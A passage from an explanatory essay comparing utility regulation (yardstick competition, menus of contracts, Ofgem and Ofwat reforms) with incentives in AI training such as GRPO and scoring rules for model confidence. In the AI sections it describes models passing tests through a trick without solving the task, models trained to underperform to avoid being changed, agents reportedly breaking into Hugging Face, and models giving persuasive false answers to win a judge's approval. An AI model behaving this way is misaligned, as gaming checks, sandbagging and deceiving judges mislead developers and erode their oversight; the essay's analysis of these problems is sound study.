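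If the regulator compares only operating costs and pays for investment separately, a company can gain by replacing equipment it could have repaired. Its operating costs fall, its score rises, and it earns a return on the new equipment.

### Collusion in the laboratory

Under Shleifer's rule, a company's own report doesn't affect its allowance, so a false report would change only what the other companies receive. But companies gain as a group if they all keep their costs high. *Collusion under Yardstick Competition* (Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues, 2004) reports that the Dutch energy regulator recognised both points in 2001, when it was choosing between yardsticks.

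Potters and colleagues tested the two main versions of the rule on students at Tilburg University. Each pair of students ran two monopolies for 50 rounds and chose a cost level between 0 and 25 each round. High costs brought a private benefit, representing an easier life for managers. The first version capped a firm's price at the other firm's cost, and the second capped it at the average of both firms' costs. The best cost level for society was 4, and the best for the two players together was 20.

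| | Other firm's cost | Average of both |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost without collusion | 4 | 13.1 |
| Predicted points per round without collusion | 144 | 353 |
| Points per round with full collusion | 400 | 400 |
| Average number of rounds with full collusion | 27.3 | 11.3 |
| Share of the greatest possible benefit to society | 76% | 88% |

The first version is perfect in theory but did worse in the experiment. Honest competitors earn so little under it that collusion is worth 256 points a round, compared with 47 under the average. Potters and colleagues suggest that the first version also makes cooperation easier to recognise. When a firm's own cost has no effect on its own price limit, raising that cost can only be a favour to the other firm. Collusion tended to break down in the last few rounds, when players had little future cooperation to lose.

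Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015), in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, found the opposite overall. Their players could chat, worked in groups of two or three, and often ran firms of unequal size. Prices averaged 9.7 when the yardstick left out a firm's own cost and 10.3 when it included it, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. Players colluded fully in 53 percent of rounds under both rules. In the remaining rounds, leaving out a firm's own cost did better because its stronger incentive could take effect. With two equal firms, as in the earlier experiment, it led to slightly higher prices, but the difference could have been due to chance.

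The choice between those two rules mattered less than collusion did. Full collusion meant a price of 12. Without collusion, the predicted price was 1 under the first rule and between 4 and 7 under the second, but the average prices under both rules were much closer to 12. A third rule, which paid every firm the cost of the most efficient one, had the worst result in the part of the experiment that tested it, with an average price of 11.7. Although this was the toughest standard, the most efficient firm's own cost set its price, so it earned nothing by lowering that cost further.

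The second experiment may exaggerate the danger because the students, unlike real companies, could not be fined for forming a cartel. Competition law is less help against the silent cooperation in the first experiment.

*Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2017) studies the version of yardstick competition that includes a firm's own cost. Its theory predicts that adding firms of equal size may make collusion easier, and its experiment suggested an even stronger effect. Firms of different sizes colluded less, and prices were lower. This is awkward for regulators because similar firms are the easiest to compare.

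### Scoring an answer against its group

GRPO, the training method that compares each answer with its group's average, applies almost the same rule to an AI model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced it in 2024. The method calculates an "advantage" for each answer:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose three answers score 110, 100 and 90 points. Before the division, their advantages are +10, 0 and −10. If a harder question lowers every score by 20 points, the advantages stay the same. An older approach trains a second model to predict how well an answer should score, but GRPO estimates this from the other answers, much as a regulator can tell from other companies' costs that copper has become expensive.

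GRPO compares each answer with an average that includes that answer. Comparing each answer only with the others, as Shleifer's rule would, gives advantages of +15, 0 and −15. Including the answer multiplies each advantage by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of answers in the group. The same shrinkage weakens a utility's incentive, but it hardly matters in GRPO because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

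A drawback of the division is that trivial differences count as much as large ones. Scores of 101, 100 and 99 produce the same advantages as 110, 100 and 90. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 revision, leaves the division out. DAPO, another revision from that year, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, because the model learns nothing from equal scores.

### When every answer has the same flaw

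Suppose a grader gives 1 point to any program that passes its tests, and the model finds a trick that passes them without solving the problem. The table shows the advantages, before any division, in a group of eight answers where only the answers that use the trick pass.

| Answers using the trick | Advantage with the trick | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
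| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | (no such answer) |

When the trick is rare, the comparison strongly reinforces it. Once every answer uses it, all the scores are equal and training no longer encourages or discourages it. The problem comes from the grader, and scoring each answer separately would also have reinforced the trick.

Comparing answers with one another causes a further problem after the developer has repaired the grader. If all eight answers still use the trick, they all score 0, and their advantages are still 0. Training can correct the habit only in groups where at least one answer solves the problem without the trick. If the model uses the trick 90 percent of the time, 57 percent of groups contain at least one answer without it. At 99 percent, only 8 percent do, and an answer without the trick must still be correct. A fixed standard, such as a penalty for any score below 0.5,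 would at least discourage the trick in every group.

A developer should therefore look at groups with equal scores before discarding them. Eight perfect scores may mean that the model has mastered the question or that it has found a trick, and the developer can't tell which from the scores alone.

Answers from one model are also much more alike than any two utilities are. The students in Tilburg took many rounds to settle on high costs, whereas copies of a model start with the same tendencies and don't need to reach an agreement. But the students earned more by colluding, while identical answers all get an advantage of zero, so ordinary training doesn't reward a model for making its answers alike. Equal scores would help only a model that acts to avoid being changed, like those researchers trained to underperform.

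Copies that work as agents can communicate, too, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) considers systems in which a supervising model gives tasks to other agents and combines their answers, for instance by a vote. The paper argues that the supervisor is like an employer, because it can't see everything the agents have read or how they reached their answers, and the agents may have their own goals.

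Even when agents are honest, voting loses much of its value if they make the same mistakes. If three agents are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the vote is unanimous each time it is wrong.

A regulator with too few comparable companies at home can add foreign ones to the comparison, and a developer can add an answer from a person or a different model to the group. If the model is stuck in a bad habit, a sound grader will score the outside answer higher than the rest, which gives training something to reinforce. But if the grader rewards the trick, an honest outside answer can at best tie with the others, and it will score below them when it fails the tests.

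## Menus of contracts

A regulator can't judge a company's costs by comparison when only one company does the work, as with Britain's national gas transmission network, or when a project has no precedent. It then has to rely partly on the company's own cost forecast, which the company has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the company expects to spend £100 million and keeps half of whatever it underspends. If it persuades the regulator to allow £110 million, it gains £5 million without cutting its costs.

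A menu of contracts lets a regulator learn what costs a company expects by offering it a choice of terms. The company can take a larger allowance with a smaller share of any savings, or a smaller allowance with a larger share. A company that expects low costs prefers the larger share because it expects to save a lot, while one that expects high costs prefers the larger allowance.

### From Soviet factories to American telephones

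Weitzman's *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1976) analyses a bonus scheme in which each factory chose its own target. Factories knew better than the planners how much they could produce, and they argued for low targets. In a simple version of the scheme, a factory earns 2 roubles for each unit of its target and 1 rouble for each unit above it, and loses 3 roubles for each unit by which it falls short. A factory that can make 100 units earns 200 roubles if it names a target of 100. It would earn only 190 roubles with a target of 90 (180 + 10) or 110 (220 − 30). If the factory is unsure how much it can make, it does best to name the target that it is equally likely to beat or miss.

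Laffont and Tirole applied the idea to regulated companies in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986). In the earlier example of their trade-off, a network cost either £100 million or £80 million a year before any savings, and the best single sharing rate led to an average bill of £87.5 million. A regulator can do better by offering two contracts, one that repays all costs and one that pays a fixed £70 million. The owner of the cheap network can accept the fixed price, cut costs to £60 million and be left with £10 million, just enough to make up for the effort. The owner of the expensive network would lose £20 million on the same terms, so it chooses to have its costs repaid. The average bill falls to £85 million. (In practice the regulator would offer slightly more than £70 million, because at exactly that price the owner of the cheap network doesn't care which contract it gets.)

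A menu helps more when the regulator knows less about the firm's costs. If the two possible costs were only £4 million apart, the best menu would reduce the average bill by just £0.1 million compared with the best single contract.

In theory, the ideal menu may need a separate contract for every possible cost. Rogerson (2003), in *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation*, studied a menu with only the two contracts in the example, full repayment and a fixed price. If every cost within a range is equally likely and effort becomes harder at a steady rate, this menu achieves at least three-quarters of the gain from the ideal one. So, at least under those assumptions, complexity alone is a poor reason to reject menus.

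In 1990 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telephone regulator, offered the large local phone companies a menu of two options for regulating what they charged long-distance carriers to use their networks.

| | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly efficiency target | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| Company keeps all profit up to a return of | 12.25% | 13.25% |
| Company keeps half of any further profit up to a return of | 16.25% | 17.25% |

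A company that expected to earn 12 percent would gain nothing from the higher profit limits, so it would do better with the easier target. A company that expected to earn 15 percent under the easier target would keep 13.6 percent after sharing. It would keep more under the harder target as long as the extra price cuts lowered its return by less than 1 percentage point. The FCC revised the options in 1995 and returned to a single target in 1997.

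### A menu worked through

Suppose a regulator thinks a company's work should cost £100 million. The company submits a forecast, r, in millions of pounds. It then keeps a share s of any saving against that forecast and bears the same share of any overspending:

s = 0.5 − 0.01 × (r − 100)

The company also receives or pays a fixed sum that depends on its forecast. The table shows its profit, in millions of pounds, at three possible costs.

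| Forecast, r | Share kept, s | Fixed sum | Profit if cost is 90 | Profit if cost is 100 | Profit if cost is 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.6 | +5.5 | **5.5** | −0.5 | −6.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | **0** | −5 |
| 110 | 0.4 | −4.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | **−4.5** |

For any actual cost, the company earns most if its forecast was accurate. An error of £10 million in either direction reduces its earnings by £0.5 million, and an error of £20 million reduces them by £2 million.

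For any forecast, the fixed sum is −0.5 × (r − 100) + 0.005 × (r − 100)². Adding the company's share of savings and rearranging gives its profit when the actual cost is c:

profit = 0.5 × (100 − c) + 0.005 × (100 − c)² − 0.005 × (r − c)²

The first two terms depend only on the cost, and over any plausible range they grow as the cost falls, so they reward low costs. The last term depends on how far the forecast was from the cost. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that an honest forecast gives the highest expected payment. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a squared penalty of this kind for weather forecasts in 1950.

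The menu needs to reward both accurate forecasts and savings. If the regulator paid only for accuracy, a company could forecast £110 million and then waste money until it had spent that much. Under the menu, a company that has forecast £110 million still gains 40p from every pound it saves.

An honest forecast also gives the highest average profit when the company is unsure of its costs. If £90 million and £110 million are equally likely, forecasting £100 million breaks even on average, while forecasting £110 million loses £0.5 million on average. But the higher forecast reduces the worst possible loss from £5 million to £4.5 million, so a cautious company might choose it.

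The penalty is small for small exaggerations. Adding £1 million to an honest forecast costs the company only £5,000. The regulator can double the penalty by making the company's share of each saving fall twice as fast as the forecast rises. But the share has to stay between 0 and 1, and the menu above reaches those limits at forecasts of £50 million and £150 million. Doubling the penalty would narrow that range to between £75 million and £125 million. A regulator who is very unsure of the cost has the most to learn from a menu, but needs one that covers a wide range of forecasts, and so can't punish exaggeration severely.

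### Menus in Britain

British regulators used menus more than anyone else, according to Oxera's *Menu regulation*. Ofgem introduced one for electricity distribution in the price control that began in 2005 and later called it the information quality incentive. Ofwat followed for the water companies in 2010. Both started with investment, where costs are hardest to predict, and later extended their menus to total spending.

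Oxera analyzes a menu that Ofwat proposed. A company that expected to spend 95 percent of the baseline, which is Ofwat's own estimate, would earn 1.56 percent of the baseline if it forecast 95 and 1.31 percent if it forecast 105. Exaggerating its forecast by 10 percent of the baseline would therefore cost the company only 0.25 percent of the baseline, half as much as in the worked menu.

Ofgem was disappointed with the results, reporting in the consultation on its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) that companies in the first round of RIIO price controls had systematically forecast higher costs than they incurred. This doesn't prove they exaggerated, because they may have found unexpected savings, or the prices of materials and labour may have risen less than expected. But an honest forecast should already include the savings a company expects to make, and honest forecasts should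 sometimes be too low as well as too high, unless something surprised the whole industry.

Ofgem thought its baseline was the main problem. A menu encourages honest forecasts only if those forecasts can't change the baseline. For companies whose plans Ofgem didn't approve at the first assessment, the baseline combined their forecasts with Ofgem's estimates, though Utility Week (2019) reports that Ofgem's estimates had more weight.

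Even a small influence on the baseline gives the company a reason to inflate its forecast. Suppose the regulator in the worked menu sets the baseline by giving three-quarters of the weight to its own estimate of £100 million and a quarter to the company's forecast. A company that expects to spend £100 million now does best by forecasting about £113 million. This raises the baseline to about £103 million, so the company's spending looks low, and it gains £0.8 million even after the penalty for an inaccurate forecast. If its forecast has a weight of only a tenth, the company still does best by adding about £5 million to it.

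Averaging over many companies reduces each one's influence on the baseline. If sixteen companies' forecasts have equal weight, each company does best by adding about £3 million to its own. But when all of them exaggerate, the baseline rises for everyone, much as it did when students colluded under yardstick competition.

Ofgem gave several other reasons for dropping the menu. A cautious company may accept a lower average profit to avoid the risk of overspending, as in the worked example. The scheme was also complicated, and Ofgem had seen no evidence that companies paid their staff for accurate forecasts. At Edison, most planners had never heard of the incentive formula, but staff bonuses had passed on its incentive. If nobody in the company understands a menu and it affects nobody's pay, it may have little effect on the people who write the forecast.

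The penalties were small, too. Ofgem tested stronger versions of its menu and found that a company whose forecast was 15 percent too high would still lose only the equivalent of about 1 percent of its total spending. The worked menu gives almost the same figure, 1.1 percent.

The companies disagreed about what had gone wrong. Some said, reasonably, that the menu would have influenced them more if Ofgem had shared its design earlier. SP Energy Networks told Utility Week that the menu had flaws but was better than the alternative. The University of Exeter's Energy Policy Group, which had argued that the menu let electricity distributors "game the system" with inflated forecasts, welcomed its removal. In its final decision, the May 2019 *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology*, Ofgem said that announcing the design earlier would not have solved the problems it had identified.

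Britain's experience is therefore a weak test of the theory, which assumes an independent baseline and a company that knows the menu before it makes its forecast. It is better evidence about what regulators can achieve, because they turn to menus when they can't estimate costs well, which is also when they find it hardest to set a baseline without the company's help.

### What replaced the menus

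For gas networks and electricity transmission, Ofgem now sets incentive strength according to how well it can estimate a company's costs without relying on the company. If q is the share of costs that it can estimate confidently, the company's share of savings is

s = 50% × q + 15% × (1 − q)

Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Final Determinations* (2020) set incentive rates between 33 and 50 percent. This follows from Laffont and Tirole's trade-off, in which a better-informed regulator can set a stronger incentive. Two companies objected that this approach weakens the incentive where costs are most uncertain, which is where management attention might save the most money. They may well be right, but Ofgem can't tell whether a large underspend in those areas comes from good management or from an allowance that was too high.

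A separate scheme rewards or penalises a company for its business plan. A company that forecasts costs below Ofgem's benchmark receives a reward at its usual sharing rate. If the benchmark is £100 million and the company reveals that it can do the work for £90 million, a rate of 50 percent gives it £5 million at once. Revealing the lower cost is slightly more profitable than hiding it and underspending later, because the company would then have to wait for its £5 million and might lose some of it to the limit on total returns.

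The scheme is weaker where Ofgem has no good benchmark. If Ofgem removes poorly justified costs from a forecast, the company pays a penalty of 10 percent of the amount removed. Suppose a company adds £10 million to its forecast that it doesn't expect to spend. It pays £1 million if Ofgem notices, but with a sharing rate of 33 percent it gains about £3.3 million if Ofgem doesn't. The penalty therefore deters exaggeration only if Ofgem catches at least 77 percent of it.

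The companies asked for just over £24 billion, and Ofgem cut their requests by an average of 16 percent. Penalties exceeded rewards by about £61 million, mainly because National Grid's electricity transmission business had to pay £65 million. These figures don't show whether companies forecast more honestly, because a regulator can also remove costs that a company sincerely expects. Ofgem's *Future Systems and Network Regulation Core Document* (2023) kept the same broad framework for the controls that started in April 2026.

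Ofwat replaced its menu at the 2019 price review with a simpler link between forecasts and sharing terms. The lower a company's cost forecast was compared with Ofwat's view, the more it kept of any saving and the less it bore of any overspending. Ofgem considered copying this but concluded that it mainly rewarded ambitious forecasts, and that a regulator with no independent view of costs might end up rewarding companies for agreeing with an estimate that the companies themselves had supplied.

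American energy regulators have hardly considered menus. Joskow reviewed perhaps 100 orders, reports and other documents on performance-based regulation in the United States and found that they "rarely if ever mentioned" menus designed to reveal what a company knows. Policymakers had learned about such regulation mostly from consultants and national laboratories, whose reports cited little of the academic research.

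### When grading rewards guessing

A language model also has an information advantage over its developer. Researchers have found that a model's internal activity contains clues about whether its answer is right. A developer would like the model to report this information, for instance by responding "I don't know" when its answer would probably be wrong, but the usual reward gives it no incentive to.

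*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how tests can reward guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 point and everything else scores 0, a model with a 20 percent chance of being right scores 0.2 on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Guessing is the better choice however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular AI tests the paper examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer who wants to rank high on leaderboards therefore has a reason to produce a model that guesses.

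Grading is only part of the explanation. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model trained to imitate text will produce some falsehoods even if the text contains none, because it can't learn facts that follow no pattern and seldom appear, such as most people's birthdays. They argue that grading is why later training fails to remove the habit.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 50 percent the deduction is 1 point, and at 90 percent it is 9 points. (The paper gives 2 points for a threshold of 75 percent, but its formula gives 3.) A model with a chance p of being right expects to earn

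p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. This is a two-item menu like Rogerson's. The model can choose a risky contract or a safe one that always pays nothing, and its choice reveals whether its confidence is above or below the threshold.

The choice of score can change which model looks best. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge and measures what share of the questions a model doesn't get right are wrong guesses. In late 2026 this rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of right answers, but Artificial Analysis' published scores imply that its wrong-guess rate was roughly 70 percent.

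The firm also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to a threshold of 50 percent. The table compares two models, and some of its figures are calculated from the published ones.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong answers | about 5% | about 22% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

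Claude Fable 5.1 gets more answers right and scores higher if only right answers count, but Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher once a point is deducted for each wrong answer. With a 3-point deduction, Gemini 4 Carbon would score in the mid-40s and Claude Fable 5.1 close to zero. But a model told about the heavier penalty might guess less, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the question. The score differences also don't show how each developer rewarded its model in training.

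Some leaderboards have begun to penalise guessing. The headline index of Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a 10 percent weight to accuracy on this test and 5 percent to avoiding wrong guesses. Accuracy has twice the weight, but the rate of wrong guesses covers only the questions a model misses, so an extra guess changes that rate more than it changes accuracy. For a model that misses 40 percent of the questions and guesses on a tenth of those, another guess raises the index only if it has nearly a 60 percent chance of being right.

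### Paying a model for its confidence

A threshold reveals only whether the model's confidence is high enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had a model state its confidence, q, as a number between 0 and 1, and trained it with the reward

R = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Like the worked menu, the formula combines a reward for good performance with a squared penalty for a bad forecast.

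Suppose the model's best answer has a 60 percent chance of being right. Stating a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.2. If the chance of being right is p, an honest model earns p² on average, so it also earns more by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

As with the menu, the performance reward is essential. With the squared penalty alone, a model that gave an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right, and honestly reported that confidence, would score −0.24 on average. It could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which would earn a perfect score of 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could encourage this.

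The choice of scoring rule matters for the same reason. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened, so its penalties have no limit. If it replaced the squared penalty, the same honest answer would earn an average total of −0.07, and the model would again do better by being wrong on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

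| Training | Right, similar questions | Calibration error | Right, other questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On similar questions, the confidence reward almost eliminated the calibration error, and the model answered nearly as many questions correctly. On other questions, the ordinary reward made calibration worse than no training at all, which supports Kalai and colleagues' concern about right-or-wrong grading. The confidence reward halved the original error there, but the remaining gap of 21 percentage points is large, and the model sometimes expressed high confidence in contradictory answers.

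The improvement came mainly from the reward. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its error on similar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the confidence reward had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped that analysis.

Scoring rules may work better for AI models than for utilities because two of Ofgem's difficulties largely disappear. Training raises the average reward, so it doesn't normally make a model cautious in the way that leads a company to exaggerate its costs. The model also can't influence the baseline, because the right answer to each question is fixed before training starts.

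### Questions without an answer key

That second advantage exists only where somebody knows the right answer. Damani and colleagues compare each response with a known answer to set the reward, just as a regulator using a menu compares a company's forecast with its accounts. If nobody can ever check a fact, the developer cannot score the model's confidence about it.

Menus for utilities have the same limit. A company's accounts show what it spent, but not what it could have spent if its managers had tried harder. Say a company could manage on £90 million, but only with more effort than the menu makes worthwhile, so it expects to spend £100 million. From its honest forecast of £100 million, the regulator learns what the company will spend under those terms, but not that it could have managed on £90 million.

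A developer might want to know how a model would have behaved if it had been certain nobody was watching, or whether a plan the developer rejected would have worked. The developer can train the model on questions with known answers and hope that honest confidence carries over to questions like these. The results on unfamiliar questions suggest that some of it does, but the developer can't measure how much carries over to questions without known answers.

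Using a person or another AI model as the judge doesn't solve this. A proper scoring rule encourages the model to forecast whatever determines its score, which here is the judge's verdict. If a judge accepts a certain persuasive but false answer 80 percent of the time, the model scores highest on average by giving that answer and stating 80 percent confidence, even if it can tell the answer is false.

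## Leaving room for judgement

Quality terms, benchmarks and menus all fix in advance how a company's results affect what it earns. A regulator can instead have someone judge the company's performance afterwards, using more information than the formula's inputs. An inspector who visits a sewage works can see that the pumps are worn out, even if no target covers pumps.

### Why formulas need help

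A formula that allowed for 20 yes-or-no circumstances, such as a drought or a bankrupt supplier, would have to cover more than a million combinations. Regulators provide for a few of these and leave out the rest. UKRN, a network of British regulators, and Oxera, a consultancy, add that rules go out of date sooner when an industry changes quickly (UKRN and Oxera, 2026). In favour of rules, they write that regulators can estimate the costs and benefits beforehand, and that companies need some of the certainty rules provide.

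*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994), by the economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy, showed that judgement and formulas can work together when neither would be enough alone. An employer often knows that work was good but couldn't prove it to a court, so it can only promise a bonus. Workers believe the promise if breaking it would cost the employer more than paying. Suppose being trusted is worth £0.4 million a year to the employer, or £4 million in total at a discount rate of 10 percent. Workers will believe a promise of £3 million but not one of £5 million. If good work requires a £5 million bonus, the employer can use a formula that reliably pays £2 million and promise the other £3 million, which workers will believe.

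A better formula can also undermine the promise. If the formula alone would serve the employer almost as well, being trusted might be worth only £0.2 million a year, or £2 million in total. The employer would then gain by withholding the £3 million. Regulators face the same temptation, although laws and appeals make it harder for them to break their promises.

### Four ways to use judgement

A regulator can reopen a settlement before it expires, for instance when a company's costs rise for reasons nobody foresaw. This protects customers and companies from a badly wrong forecast, but it weakens the incentive to save. If a company thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the regulator will take back a large saving, each pound saved is worth only 60p to it on average. Littlechild, who had proposed BT's fixed cap, in effect had to redo his own 1994 price cap for electricity distribution. The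 Oxford economist Helm argues in *Water after the Cunliffe Commission* that the credibility of such promises in Britain never recovered from that revision and the windfall taxes of 1997.

American commissions also review whether spending was prudent, meaning that the decision was reasonable given what managers knew, or should have known, at the time. A company that built a reservoir after a careful forecast should recover the cost even if demand then falls, while one that ignored a cheaper option may not. This test is fairer than judging by results alone, but reviewers know how things turned out and may find that hard to ignore.

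Expert panels judge things that are hard to measure. One such panel helps Ofgem assess how well local networks manage flows of power. Under continuous supervision, which is common in banking, a team follows one company throughout the year and can step in before a problem shows up in the results.

### The case against desk-based regulation

Water regulation in England is now moving towards supervision. The government asked Sir Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to lead a review of the industry in England and Wales. The Independent Water Commission's *Final Report*, published in July 2025, concluded that Ofwat had relied too heavily on econometric models and needed a "less desk-based approach". In *Speech on the Independent Water Commission final report*, Cunliffe said that when the industry's performance stopped improving, Ofwat intensified its modelling, to a point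 that may have been counterproductive.

Comparing companies can't reveal a fault they all share, and maintenance shows this most clearly. Ofwat based allowances largely on what companies had spent in the past. If every company replaces 1 percent of its pipes when it should replace 5 percent, each one looks normal, and the models provide only enough money to replace another 1 percent.

According to the Independent Water Commission, Ofwat got evidence from outside its models in 2008, when it had the whole industry revalue its assets. The results implied much higher charges for wear and tear, but Ofwat found them unconvincing, adjusted the charges of only some companies, and didn't ask for another full revaluation. Scotland later did a similar exercise and found that planned investment met only 40 percent of the need. Ofwat says a resilient company can borrow or raise money from shareholders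 when its maintenance needs exceed this part of its income.

Ofwat also paid companies for submitting plans close to its own view. Ofgem saw this danger when it considered alternatives to menus. Thames Water asked for more money to maintain its assets, which were in the worst condition in the industry by Ofwat's own measures. Ofwat judged the plan inadequate, partly for lack of evidence, and imposed a £141 million penalty. The Independent Water Commission's *Summary Report* recommends abolishing the scheme because it discourages companies from saying what they need to spend.

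Ofwat's outcome delivery incentives had also become complicated and severe. They began with two compulsory measures, plus others that each company chose, and grew into a long common list with larger rewards and penalties. In the first four years of the settlement that began in 2020, these incentives wiped out the allowed return on equity at four companies. The report recommends fewer measures and more realistic targets.

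Much of this evidence came from companies and investors, who would gain from higher allowances. Ofwat was also less rigid than they suggested. Adjustments for companies' special circumstances rose from under 1 percent of everyday spending in the 2019 review to about 6.5 percent in 2024, and Ofwat assessed more than 14 percent outside its main models. But in *Introducing effective supervisory regulation* (2026), even Portsmouth Water, which describes its own performance as the best in the sector, objects to the "one-size-fits-all approach" and welcomes supervision.

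The Independent Water Commission wants the regulator to give "broadly equal weight" to the models and to what its supervisors learn. In the earlier example of a hilly territory, the company's allowance based on the models was £96 million, which left out £6 million of pumping costs. If supervisors confirmed those costs and the regulator averaged £96 million and £102 million, the company would get £99 million. But the company would gain £0.5 million for every £1 million of imaginary costs that the supervisors accepted. It would therefore have a reason to exaggerate, as under Ofgem's menus.

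### What the government proposes

The government accepted much of this in *A new vision for water* (2026), a White Paper published in January by Defra, the environment department. It proposes abolishing Ofwat and creating a single regulator for prices, pollution and drinking water. Each company would have a team with expertise in that company to oversee it and make decisions about its funding, and riskier companies would face closer scrutiny. The regulator would publish standards and a supervision manual to keep the teams consistent, and companies could appeal.

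The White Paper calls the wider principle "constrained discretion", meaning that the law sets outcomes and limits, and the regulator decides how best to achieve those outcomes within the limits. For example, the regulator might accept a wetland in place of a concrete treatment plant if it cleans the water equally well.

Much of the existing system would stay. Price reviews would continue every five years, and the regulator would still compare companies and use financial incentives, though simpler ones. The same reforms include the plan to end self-monitoring.

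Two of the proposals could weaken incentives. The White Paper would set targets relative to each company's current performance, so that a poor performer can earn credit for improving. A company that does well would then face a harder target, which is how the ratchet effect begins. The second proposal is a special regime for failing companies. Oxera (2025) notes that the version the Independent Water Commission recommended could let the regulator waive or defer penalties or revise allowances. This might stop a decline in which fines leave too little money for repairs, but a company that expects such help has less to fear from failure. Defra says entering the regime will have "genuine consequences" for owners and managers who contributed to the problem.

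The reforms still need legislation. The government had promised a Water Bill in 2026, most formally in the King's Speech in May. It had not published one by 2 December, according to *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*, a press release from the Liberal Democrats, an opposition party. Ofwat keeps its powers until Parliament passes a law and the new body opens.

### Cost, predictability and capture

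Helm thinks supervision would make regulation worse because it would add a layer of supervisors while keeping the price reviews and models. The supervisors would also need to be highly skilled, and therefore expensive. As a rough illustration, teams of 20 for each of 16 companies, at £100,000 a person each year, would cost £160 million over five years. The industry already spends an estimated £250 million preparing for each price review, so supervision would have to simplify the reviews considerably to pay for itself through savings on them.

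He also expects supervisors to take over decisions that belong to company boards. A supervisor gets blamed when something goes wrong, much like a probation officer whose client commits a crime, and so has a reason to ask for more information and steer more decisions. He adds that companies could already challenge Ofwat's models by appealing or asking for adjustments. Most, including Thames Water, didn't appeal in 2019. Helm has a rival plan, in which companies, farmers and others would bid to improve each river catchment, but his criticisms don't depend on it.

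The companies worry about predictability. Anglian Water's *Supervision and enforcement* accepts that supervisors could take better account of local conditions but warns that their decisions could vary between companies. Investors have decades of experience with incentive formulas, whereas supervision is untested for utilities with price controls. If investors demanded a return 0.1 percentage points higher on £10 billion of capital, customers would pay £10 million more a year.

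Formulas haven't made water regulation very predictable either. In November 2024, eight months before Cunliffe's report, the credit-rating agency Moody's lowered its score for the stability and predictability of UK water regulation from Aa to A (Investors in Thames Water, 2025). Oxera's *Attracting investment* (2026) says that unstable policy and highly punitive incentives have made returns harder to predict. A complicated formula that the regulator rewrites every five years may give investors less certainty than a simpler one with some judgement added.

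The most serious objection is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, because supervisors depend on the company for information, get to know its managers and may hope to work there one day. Annabelle Ong of the consultancy Frontier Economics, writing in The UK Water Report (2025), explains that water is especially exposed because there are few companies and few people with the right skills. A captured supervisor would blame too much of a company's poor performance on its circumstances. Ong also sees the opposite risk, that supervisors will trust the benchmarks more than anything the company tells them and so change nothing.

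In November 2026 the EFRA Committee gave the new regulator only tentative support and said it was "particularly concerned" about capture and weak accountability. The MPs want strict rules on hiring between the regulator and the companies, audits by Defra, and decisions that the public can see in full. Cunliffe's report had proposed similar hiring restrictions, and higher pay so the regulator could keep its experts.

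These safeguards should help, but some of them conflict. The new regulator will need engineers who understand sewage works, and most of them have worked for water companies. Supervision can also fall short. After the bank Northern Rock failed in 2007, Britain's financial regulator admitted that its supervision of the bank had been inadequate.

The MPs on the EFRA Committee nevertheless give one of the best arguments for judgement. Water companies have often complied with the rules while failing to reduce wastewater pollution, which the committee takes as evidence that the rules don't encourage improvement. A formula can't correct that by itself, because someone has to notice that companies are complying without making rivers cleaner.

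### AI judges with written principles

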